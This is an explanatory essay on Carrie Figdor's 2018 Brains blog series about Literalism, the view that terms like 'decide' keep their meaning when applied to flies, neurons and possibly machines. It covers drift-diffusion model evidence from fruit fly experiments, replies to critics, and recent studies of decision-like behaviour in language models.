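# Carrie Figdor's Brains Blog posts on Pieces of Mind and whether AI systems have minds

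## The question Figdor raised in 2018 and her answer, Literalism

In 2018 the philosopher Carrie Figdor wrote four posts for the Brains blog about her book *Pieces of Mind: The Proper Domain of Psychological Predicates*. A psychological predicate is a word or phrase, usually a verb, that ascribes a mental capacity or state to something, such as "decides", "remembers" or "prefers". Biologists now write that fruit flies decide and that neurons prefer, and Figdor asked how to interpret such statements. Her answer, which she calls Literalism, is that the predicates are literal and refer to the same capacities in flies and neurons as in people.

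Figdor is a professor of philosophy at the University of Iowa and a fellow at the KLI, an Austrian research institute, which also lists her as an honorary professor at Edinburgh. Before she turned to academic philosophy, she spent eleven years as a newswoman for the Associated Press in Caracas, Seattle and New York, according to the University of Iowa's *Carrie Figdor* profile. Her first book, *Pieces of Mind*, won an honorable mention for the American Philosophical Association's Sanders Book Prize in 2019.

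Brains is a group blog on the philosophy and science of mind that Gualtiero Piccinini founded in 2005. Authors often get a week there to present a new book. Figdor wrote her first post on the problem, her second on the evidence, her third on Literalism and her fourth on the rival view she takes most seriously. The series most likely began on Monday 30 April 2018, though the exact day of each post is uncertain. Brains' editors announced that she was blogging "this week" on a book due "next month", and Agenda Bookshop's listing for *Pieces of Mind* gives 24 May as the publication date. In the Brains archive, her third post comes just after the opening of a symposium on a paper by Joshua Shepherd, which Brains had scheduled for 30 April to 6 May.

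Figdor mentions artificial intelligence in only one sentence of the series, at the end of the third post. Machines otherwise come up only in the comment threads. When a reader brought up electronic components in the comments on *The Evidence*, Figdor replied that she had "confined" herself to biological creatures.

### Flies that decide and neurons that prefer

Figdor, in *The Problem*, started from the fact that peer-reviewed papers describe fruit flies and plants as making decisions, slime moulds and neurons as having preferences, earthworms as learning and bacteria as conversing. Smortchkova, in *Pieces of Mind*, a review of Figdor's book, gives two examples. The botanist Anthony Trewavas wrote in 2016 that "the root cap is an example of plant consciousness or awareness", and in 2009 Kiani and Shadlen described neurons in the parietal cortex as representing confidence in a decision. People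 have long used these words for each other and for some animals. García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, calls this the ordinary domain of psychological predicates and counts whales, birds and the great apes in it, whereas a root cap is well outside it.

Figdor takes her evidence only from peer-reviewed papers, which specialists write for each other. She agrees that neuroscientists often use mental vocabulary carelessly when they write for the public, but she treats that as a separate problem. When the argument in the comments turned to English grammar, she listed thirteen journals, including *Nature*, the *Journal of Bacteriology* and *Physical Review Letters*, and asked her critics to look first at the uses there.

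Figdor concentrates on verbs because she thinks words for activities extend to new domains in ways that words for objects do not. She had argued for this in an earlier paper in *Synthese*, and the first post takes it as given. Her examples are "cat" and "jump". "Cat" names a kind and applies only to things with a cat's anatomy and ancestry, whereas "jump" describes what something does and applies to cats, fleas and frogs despite their very different bodies. In the comments she borrows another example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who notes that planets and atomic nuclei both rotate. Since "decide", "learn" and "prefer" are also verbs, applying them to an unfamiliar subject is not enough to show that their meaning has changed.

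However, Figdor granted in the same thread that running may by definition require legs, in which case no snake can run. So somebody still has to find out whether each psychological verb, such as "decide", is like "rotate" or like "run".

The *Synthese* paper also sets out Figdor's starting position. In its abstract, which appears on PhilPeople's *Carrie Figdor* profile, she argues that claims such as "plants decide" deserve a *default* literal interpretation. This means readers should take the biologists at their word unless someone gives them a good reason not to. Much of the disagreement over Literalism is about whether anyone has given such a reason.

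### The comparison with the periodic table

Figdor explains why words that people first applied to themselves would turn out to fit bacteria by comparing psychology to chemistry. Before modern chemistry, people sorted substances largely by how they looked and what they were good for. The periodic table gave chemists objective criteria, so that a lump counts as gold because of its atoms, and pyrite does not count even though it looks like gold. Figdor thinks psychology is going through the same sort of change. The traditional standard for mental capacities is anthropocentric, meaning that the human case determines what counts as a real instance of deciding or remembering. On her account, scientists are now replacing it with criteria under which human deciding is one special case among others, and are learning to separate what any decider must have from the "bells and whistles" of the human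 version.

In *Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, Figdor allows that scientists will keep some concepts and ignore others, and that some psychological terms may not survive the change. She compares these terms to orichalcum, a metal known from ancient writings that was never included in the periodic table.

The comparison is suggestive, but in 2018 the science did not yet support it. Chemists had found a single quantity, atomic number, that orders all the elements, while psychologists had no equivalent. Figdor could offer only mathematical models of single capacities, such as the drift-diffusion model of two-way choice. She acknowledged that much depends on the claim that psychological concepts are changing in this way. She thought it implausible to deny that they *can* change, but granted that a critic could plausibly deny that they *are* changing.

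### Literal and Literal

In the book, Figdor defines Literalism as the view that, in contexts readers normally take as fact-stating, the new uses are "best interpreted as literal with sameness of reference" (quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review). A use is literal if the writer is not speaking figuratively, and Figdor calls it Literal, with a capital letter, if the word also picks out the same capacity that it picks out in humans.

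A word can be used literally and still not refer to what it refers to in everyday speech. A physicist who says that a porter does no work while standing still with a heavy suitcase is speaking literally, but "work" here refers to force acting over a distance, not to the porter's job. Someone might hold that "decide" in a paper on fruit flies is a technical term of this kind, agreeing with Figdor that the biologist means it literally but disagreeing about what it refers to.

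Literalism is a claim about meaning and reference, so it could be true even if no fly has ever decided anything. Figdor says that the new uses may all be false and the science behind them bad. She claims that the sentences are "truth-apt", meaning they can be true or false. Similarly, "life" in "There is life on Mars" means what it means on Earth, even if Mars is sterile. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reviewer warns readers that the book's subtitle might lead them to expect a ruling on which creatures predict or decide. Figdor gives none, and she does not define the words either, so someone who accepts Literalism still has no test for a particular case.

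A word can also refer to the same capacity in two kinds of thing even if the capacity differs in detail between them. Figdor's model is vision. People learn what seeing is from their own case, yet hardly anyone thinks that a mantis shrimp, whose eyes are very unlike ours, sees only in a manner of speaking. She wants the same attitude towards the "higher" capacities, and she thinks the fading line between perception and cognition supports this. She also makes a historical version of the point, using terms from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In what Sellars called the original image of the world, people treated everything as a kind of person. In the manifest image, the ordinary picture that replaced it, they kept person-words for humans, a restriction that Figdor thinks went too far.

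### "The psychological properties we possess"

Figdor responds to the natural worry that a Literalist must attribute everything in the human mind to bacteria. She denies that every living thing has all the psychological properties we possess, and distinguishes four things that last phrase could mean to show exactly what she is ruling out.

It could mean that our psychological properties are exclusively human. That is harmless if it means only that no other species has the human visual system, just as none has the human hand. Mantis shrimps likewise have a visual system that no other animal has, but humans and mantis shrimps can both see.

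It could also mean that our psychological properties are the only ones there are, which might be true too. If all claims such as "flies decide" and "earthworms learn" turned out to be false, only humans would have minds. But that would be an empirical discovery about those animals, and the claims would still have meant what Figdor takes them to mean.

Or the phrase could refer to the properties we take ourselves to have, as they seem to us from the inside. Figdor accepts that people have this perspective on themselves and denies only that it is the final authority. Her example is water, which nobody around 600 BC thought had a hidden essence, although Thales thought it was the hidden essence of everything else. Much later, people revised the concept to fit what scientists found, and came to see more clearly what they had been talking about all along.

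The conflict arises only with the stronger claim that our psychological properties really are what we take them to be from the inside. On this view, we already know what deciding is, entirely from observing ourselves, so any other candidate has to resemble the human case, down to the features of human embodiment. Figdor also objects to the "we" in this claim, because each person can observe only one mind from the inside. Those who rely on self-observation extend what they find to all other humans without hesitation, but to nothing outside the species. She thinks that nobody who regards the mind as a subject for science should accept this.

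Few of her opponents need to accept it, though. A critic can agree that introspection misleads and that scientists will find out what deciding is, and still expect them to find that flies do something else. Scientists sometimes split a concept, as when mineralogists discovered that "jade" covered two different minerals, and they might split "decision" too. The water example shows that mental concepts are open to correction, but not that the correction will favour Literalism.

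### The rival readings

Figdor sorts the alternatives to Literalism into three and notes that their defenders all keep the human standard, at least for humans. In the book she defends Literalism by arguing that the rival readings fail. The bluntest of these, which she attributes to the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, is that "neurons prefer" is nonsense, a misuse of words that no experiment could correct.

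According to the metaphor view, the words keep their everyday meaning and the scientists are speaking figuratively. A reader named Jayarava defended this view in a comment on the first post, drawing on Mark Johnson's book *The Body in the Mind*. People talk of grasping an idea, Jayarava wrote, but nobody tries to reach into another person's head to catch one. "Plants make decisions" is a similar metaphor that treats plants as agents, which lets people also say that plants battle for space and inform each other through fungi. Jayarava argued that we can explain how a plant bends or grows without an agent, and that taking the talk literally would be a step towards animism. Jayarava compared such talk to Richard Dawkins's "selfish" genes, which the philosopher Mary Midgley had attacked as a bad metaphor.

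Figdor replied that it was too early in the series for a full answer. She agreed that scientists use metaphors, but set Dawkins aside as popular science. Her main objection was that the metaphor view assumes what it has to prove. To know that "decide" is a metaphor when said of a plant, one must already know that its literal meaning excludes plants, which is the point in dispute. This is a fair answer to the comparison with grasping. Everyone knows that literal grasping is done with a hand and that ideas can't be grasped that way, but there is no such agreement about what literal deciding requires. Her objection is a weaker answer to the remark that plant growth can be explained without an agent, because that remark gave a reason for the metaphor view, though a brief one, and Figdor did not address it.

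Figdor takes the Technical view more seriously than any other rival to Literalism, and she spends most of her last post, *The Technical View, and Summing Up*, on it. Its defenders accept that the new uses are literal and that concepts are changing, but they hold that the change has produced a second referent, so that "decide" now refers to one thing in people and something lesser in flies.

In one version, which she calls Technical-Behaviorist, the lesser thing is mere behaviour. Flies behave in ways that fit a model of decision-making, and "decision" in their case refers only to that pattern. Figdor asks defenders for a motive for treating flies and people differently, and for a principle for where to draw the line. She calls it incoherent to look for that principle in Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent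 with beliefs and desires, because Dennett's approach makes no distinction between humans and everything else. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reviewer, she concludes in the book that the view seems to rest on the fact that "we're human and we have a history of downgrading nonhumans".

Figdor objects to the double standard. She assumes in her posts that mental states are real inner states, but she says that Literalism is equally compatible with behaviourism, as long as it is "behaviorism across the board". Someone who thinks that "the fly decided" reports only a pattern of behaviour can be a Literalist, provided they think the same of "the juror decided". Accepting Literalism may therefore lead someone to attribute inner states to flies or to stop attributing them to people.

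In the other version, the fly has its own, weaker capacity. Figdor calls such capacities "exsanguinated", or drained of blood, in contrast to the full-blooded human kind. She quotes Dennett, who calls the human uses the "home" cases and the others "derivative". She argues that defenders of this version have to line up three scales, with the human case at the top of each: from words with their full everyday meaning to words with a reduced meaning, from full-blooded capacities to exsanguinated ones, and from complex creatures to simple ones. They need an argument that the everyday associations of "decide", which are certainly human, determine what deciding *is*, so that anything without them is a weaker copy. Without that argument, she thinks, they have only assumed that the human case is the standard.

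The force of this charge depends on who has the burden of proof. Figdor's opponents need an argument only if the literal reading is the default, and a critic could reply that she also needs one for treating the human associations as dispensable. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reviewer objects instead that her list of rival views is incomplete. A capacity in another species might be fully cognitive and differ from the human one without being inferior to it. Comparative psychologists widely accept that capacities vary in this way. This "adjacent" reading avoids the complaint about downgrading animals, and an argument by elimination is weak if it omits a plausible alternative. Defenders of the reading would still have to say where one capacity ends and an adjacent one begins. Figdor closed her series by asking everyone something similar, namely which features of human cognition are essential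 to it and what evidence best distinguishes them from the rest.

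## The evidence from mathematical models, and whether evidence can settle the matter

In *The Evidence*, her second post, Figdor divided the grounds on which scientists extend psychological predicates into qualitative and quantitative analogy. The evidence she trusts most is a good fit between a mathematical model and data from a new species. She said so before asking what evidence best picks out the essential features of cognition.

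Qualitative analogy rests on a resemblance that someone notices. Physicists once pictured the atom as a miniature solar system, and biologists reason similarly when they trace matching traits in two species to a common ancestor. In 2018, most of the evidence for the new uses was of this kind. Figdor sees this as a drawback because somebody has to judge the resemblance, and people usually judge other minds by comparison with their own. According to Smortchkova, Figdor ranks qualitative analogy below quantitative analogy in the book because it keeps humans as the standard.

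In a quantitative analogy, scientists extend a concept because a mathematical model of the capacity also fits data from the new domain. Figdor follows the philosopher Michael Weisberg in dividing a model into a structure, which is often a set of equations, and a construal, which specifies what the symbols stand for. Her example is the Lotka-Volterra model of predators and prey:

dN/dt = rN − bNP

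dP/dt = cNP − mP

On the usual construal, N is the number of prey and P the number of predators. Prey breed at rate r and die when they meet predators, while predators multiply when they meet prey and die at rate m. The two populations therefore rise and fall in linked cycles. The equations become a model of cod and sharks in the Adriatic only when a modeller construes them that way. Scientists have since applied the same equations to foxes and rabbits, to wages and jobs, and to the tips of growing capillaries and the chemical that attracts them.

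Figdor's key premise is that scientists choose where to try a model, but whether the data fit is "not up to us", provided that nobody manipulates the data. If a model of a cognitive capacity fits a new creature, she counts that as strong prima facie evidence (evidence that stands unless something outweighs it) that the creature has the capacity. She calls this evidence objective because it does not depend on whether the creature seems like a person.

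### How the drift-diffusion model works

Her main example is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978 for quick choices between two options. A student might have to press a key to report whether a blurred picture shows a house or a face. The model represents the student's evidence as a running tally that starts at 0. On average the tally drifts towards the correct answer at a rate v, but noise of size s pushes it up and down along the way. If it reaches +a the student answers correctly, and if it reaches −a first the student answers wrongly. Two formulas follow:

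accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

The decision time leaves out the time the student needs to take in the picture and press the key, which the model treats separately. With time in arbitrary units, the formulas give these results:

| Case | Drift v | Threshold a | Noise s² | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
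| Higher threshold | 1 | 2 | 1 | 98% | 1.93 |
| Weaker evidence | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Weaker evidence, less noise | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 88% | 1.52 |

Doubling the threshold cuts the error rate from 12% to 2%, because a run of misleading noise rarely carries the tally to −2, but each choice takes about two and a half times as long. Psychologists see this speed-accuracy tradeoff when they tell people either to hurry or to be careful. Blurring the picture halves the drift, which makes the student slower and less accurate. To get back to 88% accuracy with the noise unchanged, the student would have to raise the threshold to 2 and take 3.05 units of time per choice, four times the baseline.

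### The experiments on fruit flies

Shamik DasGupta, Clara Howcroft Ferreira and Gero Miesenböck at Oxford tested the model on flies and published the results in *Science* in 2014. *Forkhead box P*, an entry in the online fly-gene guide InteractiveFly, describes the experiment. The researchers used electric shocks to teach flies to avoid a particular concentration of an odour. They then put each fly in a narrow chamber where that concentration flowed in from one end and a weaker one from the other. The two streams met in a zone 7 millimetres wide, and they timed how long the fly spent there before it chose a side.

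The flies were right nearly every time when the weaker stream had 10 to 20% of the strength of the other, but did no better than chance at 90%. DasGupta told the student newspaper Cherwell that easy choices took about 1.5 seconds and hard ones up to 3 (*Oxford research finds that fruit flies think before acting*, 2014). The flies were slowest in the hardest tests, where the total amount of odour was greatest, so they were not just waiting until they could smell something. The drift-diffusion model fitted both their speed and their accuracy.

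The team also screened 41 strains with candidate mutations and found that flies with a mutated FoxP gene were as accurate as normal flies but slower, especially on hard choices. The mutants walked through the rest of the chamber at normal speed, and diluting the odours a thousandfold affected them no more than it affected normal flies. When the researchers fitted the model to the mutants, the drift rate was 38% lower and the threshold somewhat higher than for normal flies.

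Figdor mentions FoxP because mutations in the related human genes are associated with cognitive deficits. This association supports her case less than the timing data do. In the University of Oxford's *Fruit flies show mark of intelligence in thinking before they act* (2014), Miesenböck warned that calling FoxP a "decision-making gene" would probably be wrong. Mendoza and colleagues, who also worked on the gene that year, suggested that the mutants' slowness might be a motor problem, though the normal walking speeds are evidence against this.

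Groschner, Chan Wah Hak and colleagues (2018), in *Dendritic Integration of Sensory Evidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, later recorded from a group of about 160 neurons in the fly that add up small inputs until their voltage reaches the level at which they fire. They estimated that about 1.3 seconds of each reaction time was spent on things other than deciding, mostly walking. Once they subtracted that, the average wait for the first spike matched the average decision time. The mutants had a normal firing threshold, but their drift was 0.53 of normal and their noise 0.52. This is close to the last row of the table, where halving both leaves accuracy unchanged and doubles the time.

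The 2014 fit had attributed part of the mutants' slowness to a higher threshold, whereas the recordings pointed to lower noise. Behaviour alone could not have distinguished these explanations, because multiplying v, a and s by the same number doesn't change the result of either formula. So even a perfect fit to an animal's choices doesn't fully determine the inner process.

The 2014 experiment varied the difficulty of the task, but it left a gap in the comparison with people because flies can't be told to hurry. In *Transient photocurrents in a subthreshold evidence accumulator accelerate perceptual decisions*, Wong, Talbot and Miesenböck (2023) found a substitute for that instruction. They engineered the same neurons to respond to red light and gave them a single 25-millisecond pulse as the fly entered the zone. The flies then chose sooner, mostly on hard tasks, and were slightly less accurate,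 as if the decision threshold had been lowered. The researchers also tested a rival model in which nothing accumulates and the fly just waits for one strong enough sample, but the data decisively favoured accumulation. The drift-diffusion account of flies is therefore better supported now than when Figdor wrote her posts.

### From a good fit to a shared capacity

None of this yet shows that a fly *decides* in the same sense as a person. To argue that it does, Figdor adapted a familiar argument for believing that other people have minds.

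| Step | Original argument | Modified argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | My mental states cause my behaviour. | My decision-making processes cause my choosing behaviour. |
| 2 | Others behave much as I do. | One quantitative model covers my choosing behaviour and that of others. |
| 3 | Either mental states cause their behaviour too, or I am unique. | Either the model has the same construal for them, or I am unique. |
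| 4 | The view that they are like me explains both cases, so it is better. | The view that the construal is the same explains all the cases, so it is better. |
| 5 | So others probably have mental states. | So others probably have decision-making processes. |

Figdor claims only that anyone who accepts the original argument needs a reason to reject the modified version. Pointing out that flies aren't human doesn't provide one, because it assumes what is in dispute. Someone who finds the original argument weak may reject both, and Figdor says she is not trying to refute solipsism.

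Step 3 is the weak point. People can doubt that flies decide without thinking themselves unique, because people, apes and crows might all decide while flies do something else that follows the same curve. Figdor's own ecological example shows how this could happen. The predator-prey equations also fit wages and jobs, but nobody infers that wages prey on jobs, because economists kept the structure and replaced the construal. A good fit to the data does not by itself determine what the symbols in the equations stand for.

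In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, an article that develops a chapter of the book, Figdor grants that successfully extending a model to a new domain does not show that the words interpreting its equations keep their meaning. She relies instead on general scientific practice, in which researchers apply one model of rotation or oscillation to very different things and take it to describe the same activity in each. For flies, the interpretation of the equations now also has direct support. Groschner and colleagues found cells that add up information about the odour, so "evidence accumulates" describes something in the fly's brain as well as a term in an equation.

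Smortchkova raises a different difficulty, about the human side of the comparison. Ratcliff's model was already highly abstract when he applied it to students. It covers pressing one of two keys but not deciding to change careers. So when scientists say that flies "decide", they may be using a technical term that had already departed from the everyday word before anyone tested a fly. If so, "decide" could refer to the same thing in students and flies, as Literalism requires, but to something narrower than what most people mean by deciding.

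### Drayson's objection

Zoe Drayson developed the most detailed criticism of the modelling argument in *Why I am not a Literalist* (2020). She points out that equations for the flow of liquids also predict the flow of road traffic, since density and speed are related in the same way in both, but traffic is not a liquid. Whether a model's fit to two systems reveals a shared property depends on how models represent the world, a question that Figdor had set aside in the book. Drayson adds that nobody learned from the drift-diffusion model that humans make decisions. Psychologists assumed this when they built the model, so she asks why the same model should be able to show that flies make decisions.

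Drayson also thinks Figdor ignores evidence on the other side. In some other models of decision-making, the decider identifies a goal, retrieves options from long-term memory and selects a rule for comparing them. Others describe activity in a region of the primate cortex. Drayson says these models do not apply to flies, which lack the necessary brain structures or reasoning skills. Figdor allows that if the drift-diffusion model fitted a body of water, there would be legitimate scientific reasons to deny that the water decides. Drayson thinks there are also such reasons to deny that flies decide. Figdor regards the other models as human-centred, but Drayson replies that the drift-diffusion model started with humans too.

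The part of this about brains looks weaker now, because Groschner and colleagues had already described a neural mechanism for choice in flies. Wong and colleagues note that stimulating the corresponding area in monkeys also works like lowering the threshold. The part about reasoning still holds, because no one has shown a fly reviewing its options. But psychologists call it a decision when a student takes half a second to tell a house from a face, and the student probably doesn't review options either.

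Finally, Drayson argues that even if flies decide, this would not be the radical conceptual change that Figdor describes. People might have discovered only that there are more deciders than they thought. Many philosophers were already prepared for that, because functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, have long allowed that octopuses and Martians could have the same mental states as us. Drayson also suspects that Figdor uses the model in two incompatible ways. If fitting the model is *evidence* that flies decide, then deciding must be something more than fitting it. If "decide" now refers to fitting the model, then Figdor has made a stipulation rather than a discovery. The objection about conceptual change threatens Figdor's comparison with the periodic table more than it threatens Literalism, which could be true without any change in the concept.

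In *Why literalism is still the best game in town*, Figdor (2020) answered Drayson and two other commentators. She says Drayson accuses Literalism of mistakes about fundamental metaphysical issues, and she concludes that the exchange leaves the view stronger. Her article on the homuncular fallacy, written before Drayson's commentary, contains a response to the point about rival models. People know what rotating is from spinning tops and ballerinas, and the equations of angular momentum then give them a standard for judging whether things they cannot easily observe, such as atomic nuclei, also rotate. She thinks the drift-diffusion model can do the same for deciding, but that a diagram of boxes and arrows cannot, because it specifies no pattern of behaviour that anyone could check for in another species. On this account, the failure of such a diagram to fit flies is not evidence that flies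 don't decide.

The traffic example is harder to answer this way, because anyone can check that traffic matches the pattern given by the flow equations. A Literalist could reply that "liquid" is the wrong word to test, because Figdor's thesis is about words for activities, and traffic does *flow*, perhaps literally. That reply works for "decide" only if matching the model is most of what deciding involves, and Drayson would not grant this.

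### Examples or evidence

Drayson asks whether the evidence is good enough. Two readers of the second post, Jim Hamlyn and Tony Wagstaff, doubted that evidence was relevant at all. Both drew on Bennett and Hacker's charge of nonsense.

Hamlyn borrowed a case from Hacker. If someone breaks a leg and lies on the ground groaning, calling the groans good evidence of pain is misleading, because it suggests there might be better evidence elsewhere. Groaning like that is what being in pain looks like. Similarly, a person who stays in bed reading all morning has decided not to get up, and no experiment could make this clearer. People learn what choosing is from cases like these, so in Hamlyn's view Figdor had confused examples with evidence. She replied by asking how anyone knows which events are the examples. Human choices are certainly among them, but they may not be the only ones. Hamlyn's cases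 show that research on choice has to start from familiar instances, which Figdor accepts, but they do not show whether other kinds of events also count as choices.

Figdor and Hamlyn also disagreed about what Bennett and Hacker had written. Figdor first said that Bennett and Hacker were clear about what evidence would show that a brain has cognitive properties, and doubted only that it would be found. Hamlyn quoted them as saying that no one knows what would show it, and that "the point is not a factual one". Figdor then replied that they were wrong and that models do show it. Hamlyn seems to have been right about the text, but that doesn't settle whether Bennett and Hacker are right about brains.

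Wagstaff objected that decisions don't cause actions, since a person can decide to go to the cinema and then stay at home. Figdor replied that the model doesn't require every decision to lead to an action. She added that if real deciding also required free will, it would be debatable whether even humans decide. Wagstaff also objected to the grammar of "my choosing behavior" in the modified argument, because it is people who choose, not their behaviour.

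Eric Thomson defended Figdor, arguing that the phrase was a loose but reasonable description of what someone does when choosing between chocolate and raisins at a vending machine. Thomson added that no good biologist waits for an analysis of the grammar of "life" before studying living things, and admitted caring more about how a rat chooses than about the words for it. This is a good defence of the research but a weaker defence of Literalism, because Literalism is a theory about the words.

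### Parts and wholes

Bennett and Hacker separately object to sentences about neurons and brains, which they say ascribe to a part of a creature a capacity that belongs only to the whole. They call this the mereological fallacy. Hamlyn compared it to saying that a leg runs, when it is the person who runs. Hamlyn also argued that communication and intelligence evolve through competition between organisms, and that the organs of one body do not compete. Figdor asked why that should limit what a word refers to, and mentioned philosophers such as Brian Skyrms, whose work covers signalling within organisms as well as between them.

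Her main reply uses Sober's example of rotating planets and nuclei, since the nuclei are parts of the planets. A planet may not have smaller planets as parts, but she sees no reason to extend that restriction from objects to activities. In the article she answers the related worry that explaining a mind by smaller minds inside it explains nothing. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate, and this explanation is informative as long as someone can say what vibrating is and how the molecules do it. Scientists already treat learning this way. In 1981 Sutton and Barto proposed a model in which learners predict what will come next, and they meant it to apply to groups of neurons as well as to people and dogs. Two decades later Suri and Schultz used it to simulate patterns of activity in real neurons.

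In the fly experiments, a noisy tally that rises to a threshold describes both the choice a fly makes and the voltage of cells in its brain. By Figdor's criterion, that is some evidence that the cells decide too. She could accept this conclusion, but Bennett and Hacker would take it as proof that the criterion is flawed.

In the comments on Figdor's *Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, Luke Roelofs, who was sympathetic to her view, suggested that the result could be blocked if everyday psychological predicates are "maximal", meaning that nothing counts as deciding if it is part of a larger thing that decides. Oddly, a free-living cell might then decide while an identical cell inside an animal did not. Figdor rejected the principle, again because of rotation. Roelofs then asked why even objects should obey such rules. Figdor was not sure they do, though she said it seems impossible to build a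 flower out of little flowers. Roelofs offered hydrangeas as a possible exception, along with complex cells, which probably arose when one cell took in another. Figdor expected most people to accept her point about rotation but insist that deciding is an exception, and she thought the argument over that could "go on for quite a while".

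## Whether machines decide, learn, remember or believe

At the end of her third post, Figdor wrote that Literalism sets no limits in advance on where psychological language properly applies. She called the restriction to biology "empirical, not conceptual or logical", and said it may well be temporary given the advances in artificial intelligence.

This commits her to the claim that nothing in the concept of deciding excludes machines. She therefore disagrees with anyone who says that machines can't decide because only living things can, by definition, but not necessarily with someone who says that no machine has decided anything yet, since she allows that the same could be true of flies. The restriction could even turn out to be permanent. If biologists discovered that every real decider has to keep itself alive, that would be an empirical reason to exclude most machines. Figdor doesn't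 say what evidence would lift the restriction. Her argument from mathematical models is the obvious candidate, but she never applies it to a machine in the posts. The restriction also describes the papers she collected better than it describes science in general, because computer scientists had been writing since the 1950s that machines learn.

### The exchange about memristors

Readers questioned Figdor about machines in the comments on *The Evidence*. Tony Wagstaff mentioned a *New Scientist* story about amoebae that anticipate cold spikes, and was willing to believe that amoebae do this voluntarily, but not that memristors do. Memristors are electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through them, and engineers can use them to imitate the amoebae. Wagstaff argued that titanium dioxide, a material used in memristors, "has no choice but to act in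 the way that it does", and that a working adding machine must do the sum, whereas a person can refuse.

Wagstaff later drew a finer distinction between taking a decision and making one. A computer that follows an "if … then … else" instruction goes through a decision-making process and *takes* the decision, because nobody else is there to take it. But its designers *made* the decision, and the computer can't choose which one to take.

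Jim Hamlyn quoted Figdor's sentence on AI and applied the argument about competition between organisms to machines. He wrote that AI "never does anything for itself, let alone for its species". As a test for deciding, this seems too strict. A referee who awards a penalty has decided something, though not for their own benefit. Hamlyn could reply that referees belong to a species that evolved to look after itself, but his objection would then be about where a capacity came from.

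Figdor replied that she had not argued that memristors have mental states and that she would consider non-living cases in future work. When she returned to the question "do memristors choose?", she said the first step is to ask how anyone determines what choosing is. People might rely on what is familiar to them, or they might have better evidence that contradicts it. She thought they had better evidence, but she did not define choosing or say whether memristors do it.

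### A device that imitates a fly

Wagstaff's best objection, made late in the thread, was that engineers could in principle build a device that behaves so much like a fruit fly that it passes the same drift-diffusion test. Wagstaff wrote that the device would have no choice in what it does, but by Figdor's account it would be choosing. Figdor did not answer this objection in her two later comments, one about the journals she had drawn on and one recommending the book.

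Figdor comes closest to an answer when she concedes that scientists could have good reasons to deny that a body of water decides, even if it fitted the model. Such reasons are harder to identify for the device, which detects odours and picks a side, as the fly does.

A Literalist could first examine how the device works. Suppose the engineers recorded thousands of fly choices and programmed the device to look up a suitable response and delay for each pair of odours. Its behaviour would fit the model, but nothing in it would accumulate, so the model's construal would be false of it. Suppose instead that the odour sensors feed a circuit that adds up their signals and turns the device once the total reaches a threshold. The construal would then be true, as it seems to be of the fly neurons that Groschner and colleagues recorded. The Literalist could deny that the first device decides and accept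 that the second has about as good a claim to deciding as the fly. Nobody in the thread makes this argument, but it is consistent with Figdor's view that a fit is prima facie evidence and a reason to investigate how deep the similarity goes. A behaviourist Literalist, whom Figdor also allows for, could say that both devices decide.

Wagstaff would presumably say that the second device still has no choice. But if that means only that its parts work as they must, the same may be true of a fly. Wagstaff was sure that flies have a choice, but also held that a living thing and a mechanism might behave identically and that the evidence for volition is always circumstantial. On this view, there is no way to check which of them has volition.

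But the Literalist's answer implies that deciding is extremely common, because a hobbyist could build the second device from a few sensors, a capacitor and a switch. Drayson cites the philosopher Ned Block's warning that people who avoid chauvinism (denying minds to things that have them) risk the opposite mistake of granting minds to things that don't. A Literalist could accept that deciding is extremely common, as people already accept that rotating is. Or the Literalist could require a decision to matter to the rest of what the system does, as a fly's choice helps it avoid shocks. Figdor does not choose between these responses in the posts.

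García Rodríguez presents a related problem by imagining a world in which humans live among automata that look and behave just like them, until all the humans but one have died. The survivor, who doesn't know this, wrongly reasons that the others probably have minds because that is the simplest explanation of their behaviour. García Rodríguez concludes that a shared model can show *which* cognitive processes something has only if people already grant that it has some. Figdor seems to have relied on people granting this for flies, since she notes in the book that the fly study "did not aim to show that fruit flies make decisions". Fewer people would grant it for machines, so the objection is stronger for them. The Literalist's best reply is to ask what having a mind consists of, if not particular processes such as accumulating evidence or predicting rewards.

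### Deciding

Figdor's way of testing for decision-making is awkward to apply to a real AI system, because the drift-diffusion model predicts both how long a choice takes and whether it is correct, and a language model's response time depends partly on its hardware. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) describes this problem in an experiment on spotting newly coined words. GPT-4o-mini was right 98.5% of the time, compared with 91% for people, but its reaction times gave no useful information about how it reached its answers.

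Researchers can use models of choice that don't need response times. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports fitting the same model of risky choice to people and language models. The estimates differed significantly. All the language models distorted probabilities more than people did, acting as if likely events were more likely than they were and unlikely ones less likely. Gemini and one GPT model were more risk-averse, while Claude, DeepSeek and another GPT model were risk-seeking.

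Such differences wouldn't trouble a Literalist. The mutant flies also had different drift rates from normal flies, and nobody concluded that the mutants had stopped deciding. But the fit does little to establish that language models decide, because it doesn't show whether anything inside them corresponds to weighing a risk.

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, came closer to the question Figdor would want answered. They gave seven fairly small language models a task that resembles the accumulation of evidence in the drift-diffusion model. Each model saw letters one at a time, usually 40 of them, and then had to say which of two target letters had appeared more often. The perfect strategy is a running tally:

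zᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ

Here xᵢ is +1 if letter i is the first target, −1 if it is the second and 0 if it is neither. The sign of the final tally gives the answer. Every target letter should therefore count equally, wherever it comes in the sequence. The researchers estimated how much each position actually affected the answer, as psychologists do with people and animals.

When the models had to answer at once, they relied heavily on the last few letters, and in most conditions they gave the right answer no more probability than a blind guess would. When they could write out their reasoning first, they did better and weighted the letters almost equally. In the reasoning that Xue and colleagues inspected, the models went back over the letters and wrote down intermediate counts, which they then used to answer.

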